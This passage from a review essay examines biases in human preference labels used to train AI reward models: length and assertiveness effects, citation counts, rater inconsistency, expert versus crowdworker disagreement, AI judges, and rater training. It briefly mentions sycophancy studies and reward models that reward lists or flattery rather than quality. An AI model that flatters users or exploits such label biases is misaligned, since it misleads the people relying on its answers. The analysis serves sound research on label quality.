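This link to representativeness is an inference, and other explanations are possible. Some raters may enjoy detailed answers, and others may be tired or in a hurry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that raters who find an answer hard to evaluate, or who lack the motivation to try, may fall back on a rule that longer is better. A rater could follow that rule without judging how likely the answer is to be correct.

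Small-sample errors are more likely to enter when someone interprets the labels. Suppose a developer compares two models on 20 questions and raters prefer the new model's answer 12 times. Concluding that the new model is better would be a small-sample error, because two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the new model's true win rate runs from about 36% to 81%. If the true win rate were 60%, the developer would need about 200 comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

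Within one conversation, two right answers are also weak evidence that the third will be right. An assistant that is right only 70% of the time will get its first two answers right 49% of the time.

The closest thing to a direct test involves writing questions rather than rating answers. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) paid 73 crowdworkers to write 1,225 reading-comprehension questions. They looked for signs of several heuristics, including representativeness, which they measured by how often workers reused their own wording or copied from the passage. These signs correlated with the workers' scores on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Workers who showed more of these signs also tended to write questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as reading only part of the passage.

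Malaviya and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove that anyone was using a particular heuristic. Repeating a phrase is also very different from judging probability by resemblance, and these crowdworkers were writing questions, not comparing answers. A more direct test could copy the design of the Linda study. One group of raters would judge how closely each answer resembles a good one, another would judge how likely it is to be correct, and the researchers would check whether it is correct. If the likelihood ratings matched the resemblance ratings more closely than they matched the answers' actual correctness, that would be good evidence of representativeness.

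### Evidence from crowdworkers and users

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied how confident answers sounded by giving language models hidden instructions to be either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves.

The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the answer sounded assertive. They thought the cautious answers contained more errors than answers written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer when they checked, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers were asked to look for errors, so a general liking for confident writing does not easily explain this result.

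Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, and these ratings correlated strongly (0.68) with how assertive the answers seemed. Factual errors lowered the ratings much less than a refusal to answer did. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so the correlation does not show that assertiveness caused the high ratings.

The crowdworkers also had trouble judging one quality separately from another. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. This made the answer irrelevant but no less true, yet the crowdworkers marked it as containing more factual errors. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their other ratings.

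The study used models from 2023 and took the researchers' own judgements as the standard of truth, so its figures may not apply to today's systems. In work on sycophancy from the same period, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for its truthfulness and other qualities (cited in Shapira and colleagues).

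*Search Arena* (2025) describes over 12,000 votes by people who put a question to AI systems with web search and chose between two answers. The researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model and estimated each feature's effect on the log-odds. Users tended to prefer longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers that cited more sources (0.209).

The researchers also used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported a claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had almost the same, 0.27. This result is probably the closest match to judging by resemblance, because an irrelevant citation makes an answer look well sourced without making it more reliable.

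However, these are correlations. A system that searches more thoroughly may cite more pages, both relevant and irrelevant, and also write a better answer. The voters were also ordinary users asking their own questions, not raters hired to check facts. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

Researchers who voted on answers to scientific questions behaved differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. When the gap in citation counts grew by one standard deviation, the answer with more citations became 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. The researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources (1.8 points), and length had no significant effect. In a second set of 169 comparisons, raters with doctoral-level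 training again preferred fewer but more varied citations. They also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

Raters therefore do not always prefer long answers with many citations. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why. Hou and colleagues' raters had more expertise, but the kinds of question also differed. In the larger set, both answers came from the same retrieved documents, so more citations did not indicate a better search. Hou and colleagues also adjusted for how much unique content each answer had, and their raters preferred answers with more of it.

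### Bias that does not come from raters

A biased reward model does not prove that raters were biased. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. Raters chose the answer with a structured format, such as a list, 65.5% of the time when the other answer lacked one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. In Bradley-Terry terms, these shares correspond to gaps of about 0.64 and 0.18, well below the 1.5 bonus in the two-answer example. These gaps also include any real advantage the structured or technical answers had.

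Bharadwaj and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite answers so that mainly one feature changed, making some answers longer, for example, and others vaguer or more flattering. People judged 100 pairs for each of five features, with three judgements per pair. On average, the exaggerated features correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's scores (0.36).

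The reward models may have learned an association that was useful in the original data. If answers with lists are often better organised, raters may choose them for their organisation, while a reward model may learn to reward the list itself. This error would come from how the reward model generalises from the labels, so even perfectly careful raters could not prevent it entirely.

Replacing raters with language models doesn't avoid the problem. In the same study, people chose the flattering version of an answer about 50% of the time, while language models chose it about 75–85% of the time. Hou and colleagues also found that language models gave more weight to the variety of sources than researchers did, although the models had no access to the sources.

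### When raters disagree with themselves

The studies of length and tone assume that a label reflects a stable judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue. They looked at two datasets in which people rated similar items more than once on a 100-point scale, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency.

In the PRISM dataset, people rated the answers of AI systems. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One of them gave the maximum of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When two requests had the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

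In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, which suggests that these inconsistencies are not only random error. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Raters' personal characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it in advance.

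The link between inconsistency and leniency may come partly from the rating scale. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and so will look both strict and reliable. The change in verdicts shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters leads to better reward models. Their analysis of wording used only seven pairs of requests, and rating the harm of a request is a different task from comparing two answers.

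These raters' labels may still have led anyone who reads them into a kind of small-sample error. If one person can rate the same reply at 10 and at 100, a single rating is weak evidence of what that person thinks, and a developer who treats it as a settled opinion is relying on a sample of one.

### What is a label meant to record?

Whether a biased label is a mistake depends on what the rater was asked to judge. A rater who was asked which answer is more accurate and chose B was wrong, just as someone who picks the larger hospital is wrong. But a preference for long answers is not an error if the question was which answer the rater likes better. Users in *Search Arena* expressed preferences of this kind, and the paper did not treat the winning answer as the correct one.

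Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters:

- Extension: raters apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider.
- Evidence: raters provide information about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or about what a community believes or prefers.
- Authority: raters help decide how a system should behave because they represent the public.

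The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT in 2022 said they were training it towards their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with them. In work published the same year, Anthropic researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. A rater who liked long answers more than the developers did would have been a poor choice for OpenAI's project but not necessarily for Anthropic's.

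A label's role also affects how developers should check and combine labels. If there is a fact to find, agreement between raters is a good sign, and it makes sense to follow the majority. The usual justification is Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as their number grows, provided that each is more likely to be right than wrong. The raters who chose A 73% of the time meet this condition, but those who shared a bias towards B don't, so adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. High agreement among them reflects their shared bias rather than accuracy.

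If developers want to know what a community prefers, disagreement between raters may be part of what they need to record. If 60% of people prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer short ones, reporting only the majority's choice would hide the minority's views, and removing raters who disagree with the majority would make the labels a less accurate record of what people want. Representativeness and sample-size neglect are errors about probability, so neither can make a statement of taste false, but either can influence a preference that depends on a factual belief.

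A single label often mixes these roles. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne thinks these instructions could leave raters unsure whose standards to apply. If a rater chose the long answer with a mistake in it, the label would not show whether they had missed the mistake or had noticed it and still found the answer more useful. Coyne recommends asking about each quality separately and choosing raters to suit the question. Developers could then check the labels about truth against the facts and leave the labels about taste as they are.

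## Do expert raters give less biased labels than crowdworkers?

Expert raters and crowdworkers often prefer different answers, but this does not show that the experts are less biased. Most studies have no independent record of which answer was better, so they can measure disagreement but not mistakes. Experts also disagree with each other, and in two of the studies described below, they gave different labels to the same pair of answers about half the time.

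### Labelling differently and labelling better

Suppose researchers collect 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer is longer in 50 pairs and shorter in the other 50. The table shows how three invented groups of raters might choose.

| Group | Right when the correct answer is longer | Right when it is shorter | Right overall | Bonus for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
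| Crowdworkers | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.1 |
| Experts who like length equally | 95% | 66% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Experts who ignore length | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The last column uses the Bradley-Terry model's scale. The bonus is half the difference between the log-odds of a right choice in the two kinds of pair. The bonus for the crowdworkers is (ln 9 − ln 1) / 2 = 1.1.

The experts in the second row are more accurate than the crowdworkers because they see differences in quality more clearly, but they favour longer answers just as much. A reward model fitted to their labels could still learn to score long answers too highly. The experts in the third row are no more accurate overall than those in the second, but they do not favour longer answers.

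The crowdworkers choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs, but researchers could not tell from the labels alone whether the crowdworkers are biased or longer answers are usually better.

The crowdworkers who judged answers in Hosking et al. seemed more easily swayed by style than the researchers who did so in Hou et al., but the two studies used different questions and answers.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

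The MultiPref dataset, described in *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024), allows a more direct comparison of experts and crowdworkers. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons of answers from six language models, using a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, reanalysed the labels.

Jha says the experts were screened for domain expertise but does not explain how. Miranda and colleagues themselves call them expert crowdworkers, so the two groups may not have differed much in knowledge.

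Each group had only two raters, so a split left no majority. The two experts gave different labels in 50.1% of comparisons. A single expert verdict therefore needs a rule for handling splits, and the choice of rule greatly affects how often the experts and crowdworkers choose opposite winners. When Jha counted every split as a tie, this happened in 2.5% of comparisons. When a split went to the first answer if either rater had chosen it, it happened in 29.8%.

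For the main result, Jha therefore used only the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, so no rule was needed to settle disagreements within either pair. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' in 23.6% of these comparisons. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885, or about 265 comparisons. In the remaining disagreements, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

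Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, because raters agree more readily on easy comparisons. The lower figure of 2.5% is consistent with this. It treats every split as a tie, so a group names a winner only when both its raters agree. The two groups therefore name opposite winners in the same comparisons as before, about 265, but this number is divided by 10,461 instead of 2,885.

### How much of the difference is due to chance?

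Two groups of raters can pick opposite winners by chance, even when the groups don't differ. Suppose all four raters come from the same pool, and each independently has an 80% chance of preferring answer A and a 20% chance of preferring B. A pair of raters will agree on A 64% of the time and on B 4% of the time, so it will be unanimous 68% of the time. Both pairs will be unanimous in 0.68², or 46%, of comparisons. They will be unanimous for opposite answers in 2 × 0.64 × 0.04, or 5%, of all comparisons, which is 11% of those where both pairs are unanimous. That is slightly more than Jha found between experts and crowdworkers.

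This example shows that the 9.2% figure means little without a baseline. It does not show that the figure is all chance, because real comparisons vary in difficulty and include ties. Researchers could get a baseline from MultiPref by splitting the four raters of each comparison into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker. Among comparisons where both pairs agreed internally, they could then count how often the pairs chose opposite winners. If the rate were about 9%, expertise would explain none of the reversals. Jha does not report this test.

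Another result from the same preprint suggests that expertise is not the main cause. MT-Bench is a set of test questions for language models, and its authors and a group of recruited experts had compared some of the same answers. In the 246 cases where the members of each group agreed among themselves, the groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups had relevant knowledge, yet they chose opposite winners about as often as the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref did. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the questions and models were different and 8.5% of 246 is only about 21 cases.

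MultiPref shows signs of a small real difference between expert and crowd labels. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with ties counting as half. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 1 point, judging by the number of comparisons and how often labels changed. Part of the excess could come from a few raters with unusual tastes who labelled many comparisons.

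Jha also found that about half of the labels differed between the groups, whether the two models were close in quality or far apart. If disagreement came only from close calls, it should have been more common for closely matched models. But a better model does not give the better answer every time, so a large gap between two models does not guarantee an easy comparison.

### Why identical rankings are weak evidence

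Both groups ranked the six models in the same order, but they might have done so only because the models were far apart in quality. The matching rankings therefore don't show that the choice of raters is unimportant, even for comparing models.

Jha calculated how far apart two models' win rates must be for their ranking to hold. Two models swap places if the difference between their shifts in win rate is larger than the gap between them. This difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If it is normally distributed, two models 11.1 points apart will almost never swap, but two models 0.8 points apart will swap 38% of the time. MultiPref had one pair of models this close.

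When more models are ranked over the same range of win rates, the gaps between them are smaller and more neighbouring pairs could swap places. The table gives Jha's estimates for models spread evenly over the range in MultiPref.

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one pair swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | over 99.9% |

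With ten models, for example, a gap of 2.2 points between neighbours has a 19.9% chance of being too small to keep them in order. There are nine gaps, so the chance that at least one pair swaps is 1 − 0.801⁹, or 86%. This treats the gaps as independent, which is only roughly true because neighbouring gaps share a model.

The 28% estimate of the chance that the ranking would change is too low for the six models in MultiPref. The models were not evenly spread, and the closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance of some change must be at least that high. Applying the same method to the actual gaps between the models gives about 60%. Jha also got 28% by repeatedly drawing comparisons at random from the dataset and rebuilding both rankings, but that procedure starts from labels that had already produced no change, so it measures something slightly different. The corrected figure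 strengthens Jha's conclusion, because the ranking stayed the same partly by luck.

Jha argues that expert and crowd labels are even less interchangeable when developers use labels one at a time, and expects this to affect reward models, but did not train any in the preprint to test this. A reward model learns from thousands of labels together, so reversals that favour long answers as often as short ones would partly cancel there too. A shared bias towards one kind of answer would not cancel, and Jha did not examine whether either group favoured longer or more confident answers.

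Few other datasets contain the information needed to answer this question. PRISM has only one rater per conversation, and HelpSteer2, another widely used dataset, does not record who gave each rating.

### Physicians and patients

Physicians can often recognise a persuasive but wrong medical answer that a patient would miss. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked four physicians to judge the accuracy of a language model's answers to 150 real questions from a health website. Their combined verdicts put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. Members of the public then rated a selection of answers from each group, along with answers written by doctors, without knowing which were which.

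The public rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and said they would be likely to follow the advice. Length does not explain this, since all three kinds of answer averaged 40 to 47 words. In a separate test, people correctly guessed whether an answer came from a doctor or an AI system only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce.

The study shows that laypeople can miss problems that physicians see, but it cannot show how many the physicians missed, because their verdicts were the standard for accuracy. The "low accuracy" category also included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so some may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The study used an early language model, and current models may make fewer errors or errors that are harder to spot.

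Physicians in this study were also biased, rating AI answers higher when they did not know where the answers came from. The public trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had given them. The source can be useful evidence for a reader who cannot check an answer, but physicians who can judge the content have less reason to rely on it.

Experienced physicians may agree on which of two answers is better without agreeing on what is wrong with the other. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) asked three physicians with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience to review 70 medication questions that staff had sent to a hospital's drug information centre. Each question came with one answer from the centre and one from ChatGPT 3.5, unlabelled and in random order.

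All three preferred the centre's answers and found more factual errors in ChatGPT's. Krichevsky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.943 for which answer was preferred but 0.486 for whether an answer contained a factual error, below the researchers' minimum of 0.667 for moderate reliability.

The preference labels alone make these raters look almost interchangeable, but on many answers at least one of them must have missed an error or seen one that was not there. The study cannot show whether experience helped, because it had only one physician at each level and any difference between them could be personal. ChatGPT 3.5 was also so much worse than the centre that the preferences were easy, and raters would find it harder to choose between two good answers.

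Hiring medical experts does not make a preference label more accurate if both answers are medically sound. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) reports 695 choices that 49 medical evaluators made between four language models' answers to health questions from Reddit. The questions were easy for all the models, and the researchers attributed the choices mostly to personal preference. With six pairs of models, there were only about 116 choices per pair, so even a 58% to 42% split could be due to chance.

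*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that health professionals in blind comparisons have also preferred AI answers to physicians' answers. They mentioned clarity, completeness and empathy as well as correctness. This preference was not a bias if the AI answers were better in those respects, but if they were only smoother, the professionals made the same mistake as the crowdworkers who trusted assertive answers. The paper also cites research in which fluent answers were not always correct.

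Experts are hard to compare directly with laypeople when researchers ask the two groups different questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) showed five physicians and ten laypeople the same 90 answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians rated medical accuracy, completeness and possible harm, among other things. The laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and useful the answers were. For one model, laypeople found answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate. Lay labels could plausibly work against accuracy in this way, since a correct answer may need more qualifications. But the researchers compared several pairs of ratings for three models, so this link could easily have arisen by chance. They also never asked the laypeople which answers were accurate.

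### Specialists who disagree with each other

Judging long reports is a harder test of expertise. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five specialists, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to judge AI-written reports on computer science. The specialists read three reports on the same question and ranked them, which took 45 to 50 minutes per set. Two specialists ranked each set, and the researchers turned the rankings into 600 pairwise comparisons.

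The two specialists gave the same label in 55% of comparisons. In many of the others, one chose a tie and the other a narrow win. Hwang and colleagues write that agreement rises to 82.9% if these cases get half credit. That figure cannot be right as described, because half credit would raise agreement to at most 77.5% (55 + 45/2), even if every difference involved a tie.

Agreement also depended on which systems the reports came from. Several of the six systems were about equally good, and the specialists agreed much more often when the researchers kept only a strong, a middling and a weak one. An agreement rate therefore depends as much on the answers as on the raters, and a high rate is not a sign of better judgement when the answers are easy to tell apart in quality.

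Some of the disagreement was about what makes a good report. The specialists also rated each report's relevance, coverage and citations. One specialist's overall preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended heavily on whether the citations supported all the claims. Neither is mistaken if the question is which report they prefer.

An expert's own knowledge can also affect their ratings. In *Savaal* (2025), experts answered multiple-choice questions written by an AI system, saw the system's answer and then rated the question. Experts who had chosen a different answer gave the question lower marks for clarity, usability and the quality of its options. These marks may have been fair, since an unclear question is easier to get wrong and the system's answer was sometimes open to doubt, or the experts may have blamed the question for their own mistake. Researchers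 could separate these explanations by having someone else check the questions first.

### Whose judgement do AI judges resemble?

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers, and justify this by showing that the models often agree with human raters. The level of agreement depends on which raters they choose. Jha had three AI judges label a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts.

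| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference | Difference over all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 2.2 points |

The first three columns of figures leave out comparisons in which a judge changed its choice when Jha swapped the order of the answers. The last column, which Jha planned as the main measure, includes them. The direction of the differences is consistent, but their size is uncertain because they are smaller on this measure and the confidence interval reached zero for two of the three judges.

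Swapping the order of the answers reversed the judges' verdicts in 24% to 45% of comparisons, a larger effect than the choice of raters had. Jha withdrew an early suggestion that this inconsistency was hiding part of the judges' preference for crowd labels. If it had been, the most consistent judge should have shown the strongest preference, but it showed the weakest. Another possible explanation is that developers train such models on labels from crowdworkers, but Jha could not check this without knowing where the training data came from.

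A simpler explanation is that the experts' labels may have contained more random error than the crowdworkers', which would make any judge agree with them less, whatever its biases. The experts disagreed with each other half the time, but Jha does not report how often the crowdworkers disagreed.

Hwang and colleagues saw a similar pattern among specialists. An AI judge's scores agreed with the preferences of specialists who had picked questions in or near their field in 65% of comparisons. Agreement was 57% for specialists who had written questions about their own research. They concluded that AI judges can imitate a general researcher better than someone who knows a topic deeply.

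Those percentages come from 60 and 75 comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance. The two rounds also used different questions, and one of the systems had to be replaced between them. On one measure the result was reversed, and the judge agreed more with the deep experts about which paragraphs were irrelevant. A follow-up gives the conclusion slightly more support. When the researchers showed specialists the judge's reasons for disagreeing with them about relevance, those less familiar with the topic conceded more often, while the deep experts tended to call the disagreement a matter of opinion.

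In medicine, too, AI judges often differ from experts. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of real cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. But in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), experts sided with an AI system over crowdworkers. Three researchers with doctorates read 20 essays to which the AI system and crowdworkers had given very different empathy scores. Without knowing the source of either score, at least two of the three preferred the AI system's score for 18 of the essays. However, the three had co-written the paper, and the 20 essays were the most extreme disagreements, where a careless crowd label is especially likely.

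None of these results shows who was right. An AI judge and a crowdworker who agree may both have recognized the better answer, or they may both have preferred the longer one.

### Tasks with answers that can be checked

The question should be easiest to settle in mathematics and programming, where researchers don't need an expert's opinion to know which answer is right. They could show programmers and crowdworkers the same pairs of solutions, one working and one broken, and vary how long and confident the explanations were. They could then calculate each group's bonus for length, as in the invented example. None of the studies described here did this or reported separate results for mathematics or code.

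One reason may be that developers now ask raters to check such answers instead of judging them by eye. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required raters to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run any code. Raters could take advice from AI systems but had to make the final decision themselves. This is a sensible way to get accurate labels, but it means we can learn little from them about whether programmers are less impressed than other people by a confident explanation of code that doesn't work.

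Another advantage programmers have as raters is that they see almost at once whether their own code runs. Kahneman and Klein considered such prompt, clear feedback necessary for sound intuition. A physician who labels AI answers seldom learns whether they would have harmed a patient. Expertise might therefore protect against bias in some fields but not others, so a result from medicine might not hold for code.

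Machine translation researchers have been comparing experts with crowds for longer. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues found that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked translation systems differently. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) cites their study as evidence that label quality can change researchers' conclusions. Their result contrasts with the identical rankings in MultiPref, and fits Jha's argument that a ranking of only six models can stay the same by luck. Translation systems have changed a lot since 2021, and a translator's skill at comparing two versions of a sentence may not carry over to judging a long answer on an unfamiliar subject.

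Gehrmann also points out that automatic scoring often already does better than non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality labels can improve it. That is a good reason to hire experts for their accuracy, even though nobody has established that they are less biased.

### Domain expertise and statistical training

These studies compare physicians with patients, or specialists with crowdworkers, and none reports which raters had statistical training.

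Statistical training could matter for some labels. Suppose a healthy 45-year-old woman with a positive mammogram asks how likely she is to have breast cancer. One AI answer says 5% and explains that the disease is rare at her age. Another says 50% just as confidently. The second figure is far too high, but it is the median estimate of the practitioners whom Morgan and colleagues surveyed. If those practitioners judged the answers by their own estimates, many would prefer the wrong one, and they would tend to agree with each other. A rater with no medical knowledge who had learned to ask about the base rate might choose better.

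## Can training raters, or allowing for their expertise, reduce bias in labels?

Short lessons can change what raters look for and how they choose, but there is little evidence so far that they make labels more accurate. Developers can also give less weight to raters or labels they have reason to distrust. This works well in simulations when most raters are reliable, but if most raters share a bias, the bias can look like reliability. To tell the two apart, a developer needs either some answers from a source other than the raters or an assumption about which choices are mistakes.

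### Teaching people to recognise machine-written text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowdworkers whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. A passage was equally likely to come from either. Untrained crowdworkers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. They also favoured "human", choosing it about 65% of the time.

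The researchers then gave new groups of 390 people one of three lessons:

- Instructions told people to look for repetition and factual mistakes, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
- Examples gave people three practice passages, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation.
- Comparison paired each practice passage with one from the other source, and people guessed which was the machine's.

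| Lesson | Correct answers | Answers of "human" | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 63% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Only the examples produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The examples also raised confidence much more than accuracy. The comparison lesson almost removed the lean towards "human" but raised accuracy by only three points. A lesson can therefore reduce a bias without making people much more accurate.

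After seeing the examples, people paid more attention to a passage's content, which was more useful than its form. Content made up 50% of the reasons they gave, compared with 25% without training, while form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. But these better reasons did not lead to many more correct answers. Agreement between people did not either, as the group that agreed most, people who had read the instructions and were judging stories, was right only 50% of the time.

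Guessing who wrote a passage differs from choosing the better of two answers, and language models have improved greatly since 2020. Clark and colleagues recommended training with examples, but also suggested longer training and tasks in which people judge whether a text is useful.

Developers of AI assistants took different approaches the following year. Coyne notes that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, did not filter its raters by agreement. Anthropic chose them mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the models were, and banned a few whose work was very poor. DeepMind asked raters whether an answer broke particular rules, such as one against giving financial advice.

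### Examples can teach the wrong thing

People may also copy accidental features of the examples they see. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of test questions for language models, most of which crowdworkers had written after reading instructions with examples. On average, 73% of the examples for a dataset followed the same wording pattern, and so did 61% of the items the crowdworkers then wrote. In one set of questions about the length of events, every example began with "how long", and so did 88% of the questions collected, although people could just as well have asked "for how much time" or "what is the duration".

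When Parmar and colleagues compared questions collected with and without examples for two of the datasets, the patterns were much less common without them, though some of this overlap could still come from the task itself. Having more examples did not necessarily help, since crowdworkers exaggerated a pattern in some datasets that had relatively many. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random selection of examples from a varied pool.

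These crowdworkers wrote text rather than compared answers, so the study does not show that guidelines bias preference labels, though they plausibly could. If every example answer in a rater's guidelines is a long list with headings, the rater may learn to reward headings. Raters who read the same guidelines would then share the bias.

A checklist of specific questions may also help, because Truong's lesson on the conjunction fallacy worked much better with a reminder, and a developer can put a reminder on the screen beside every comparison. For example, the developer could require raters to write down how common breast cancer is before they judge an answer about a positive mammogram. However, Truong tested reasoning problems, so a checklist still needs to be tested with raters.

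### Teaching people to choose by a rule

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments with people whose preferences were used to train a reward function. Participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal, which ended the game. Everyone learned these scores before comparing paths.

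There are at least two reasonable ways to compare paths. One is to count the points collected along each path. The other is to judge the decisions by their regret, which is how far they fell short of the best possible play.

Suppose the goal is six moves away, so going straight there would earn 50 − 6 = 44 points. One path makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. It has collected −3 + 2 = −1 point, and the vehicle now needs nine more moves to reach the goal, so it can finish with at most −1 + 50 − 9 = 40 points. Its regret is 44 − 40 = 4. Another path makes three moves towards the goal without finding a coin. It has collected −3 points but can still finish with 44, so its regret is 0. The second path therefore reflects better decisions, even though the first has collected more points.

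Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to use one rule or the other, and compared each group with a control group. They then fitted a reward function to each group's labels and checked whether a vehicle following it would perform almost perfectly.

| Change | Target rule | People (control group) | Did labels follow the rule more closely? | Was the learned reward better? |
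|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's score under the rule | Points | 39 (42) | Yes | Yes |
| Showing each path's score under the rule | Decisions | 43 (42) | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule | Points | 10 (10) | Yes | No, worse |
| Teaching the rule | Decisions | 10 (10) | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule in a different game | Points | 10 (10) | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule in a different game | Decisions | 10 (10) | No | Yes |
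| Asking which path has "better immediate outcomes" | Points | 9 (9) | Slightly | Yes |
| Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" | Decisions | 9 (9) | No clear change | Yes |

Showing people the scores worked, but a developer could not do this because it requires already knowing the reward that the labels are meant to reveal. Teaching the rule is more practical, and the training transferred to a new game for the points rule but not for the decisions rule, which takes more calculation. People who had learned the decisions rule also found it harder to concentrate, so the training may have failed to transfer because they were tired.

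Changing the question is the easiest method, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about how each path turned out. The clearest effect, which the researchers had not intended, was that people's choices matched the quality of the decisions more closely.

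The results for labels are less certain than they look, because the statistical tests treated each person's 50 labels as if they were independent, and most groups had only nine or ten people. The researchers also judged the learned rewards by looking at graphs, without a significance test.

This experiment shows why labels can follow a guideline without being accurate. People learned the same scores and then followed whichever rule they were taught, although the rules favour different paths in some pairs. High agreement with the guideline would show that the training had worked, not that the guideline was right. In the group that learned the points rule, the labels followed the rule more closely, but the reward learned from them was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse reward to a technical difficulty in recovering a reward from labels based on points.

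They also point out that most preference labels for language models concern single answers, for which these rules hardly differ. Their method may become more useful as raters judge longer tasks. Neither their work nor Clark's experiment tested whether a lesson about base rates or small samples would improve raters' judgement.

### Paying for agreement or for accuracy

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats label quality as a problem of monitoring and incentives, in which the developer checks raters' work and makes careful labelling worthwhile. How well this works depends on what the developer checks.

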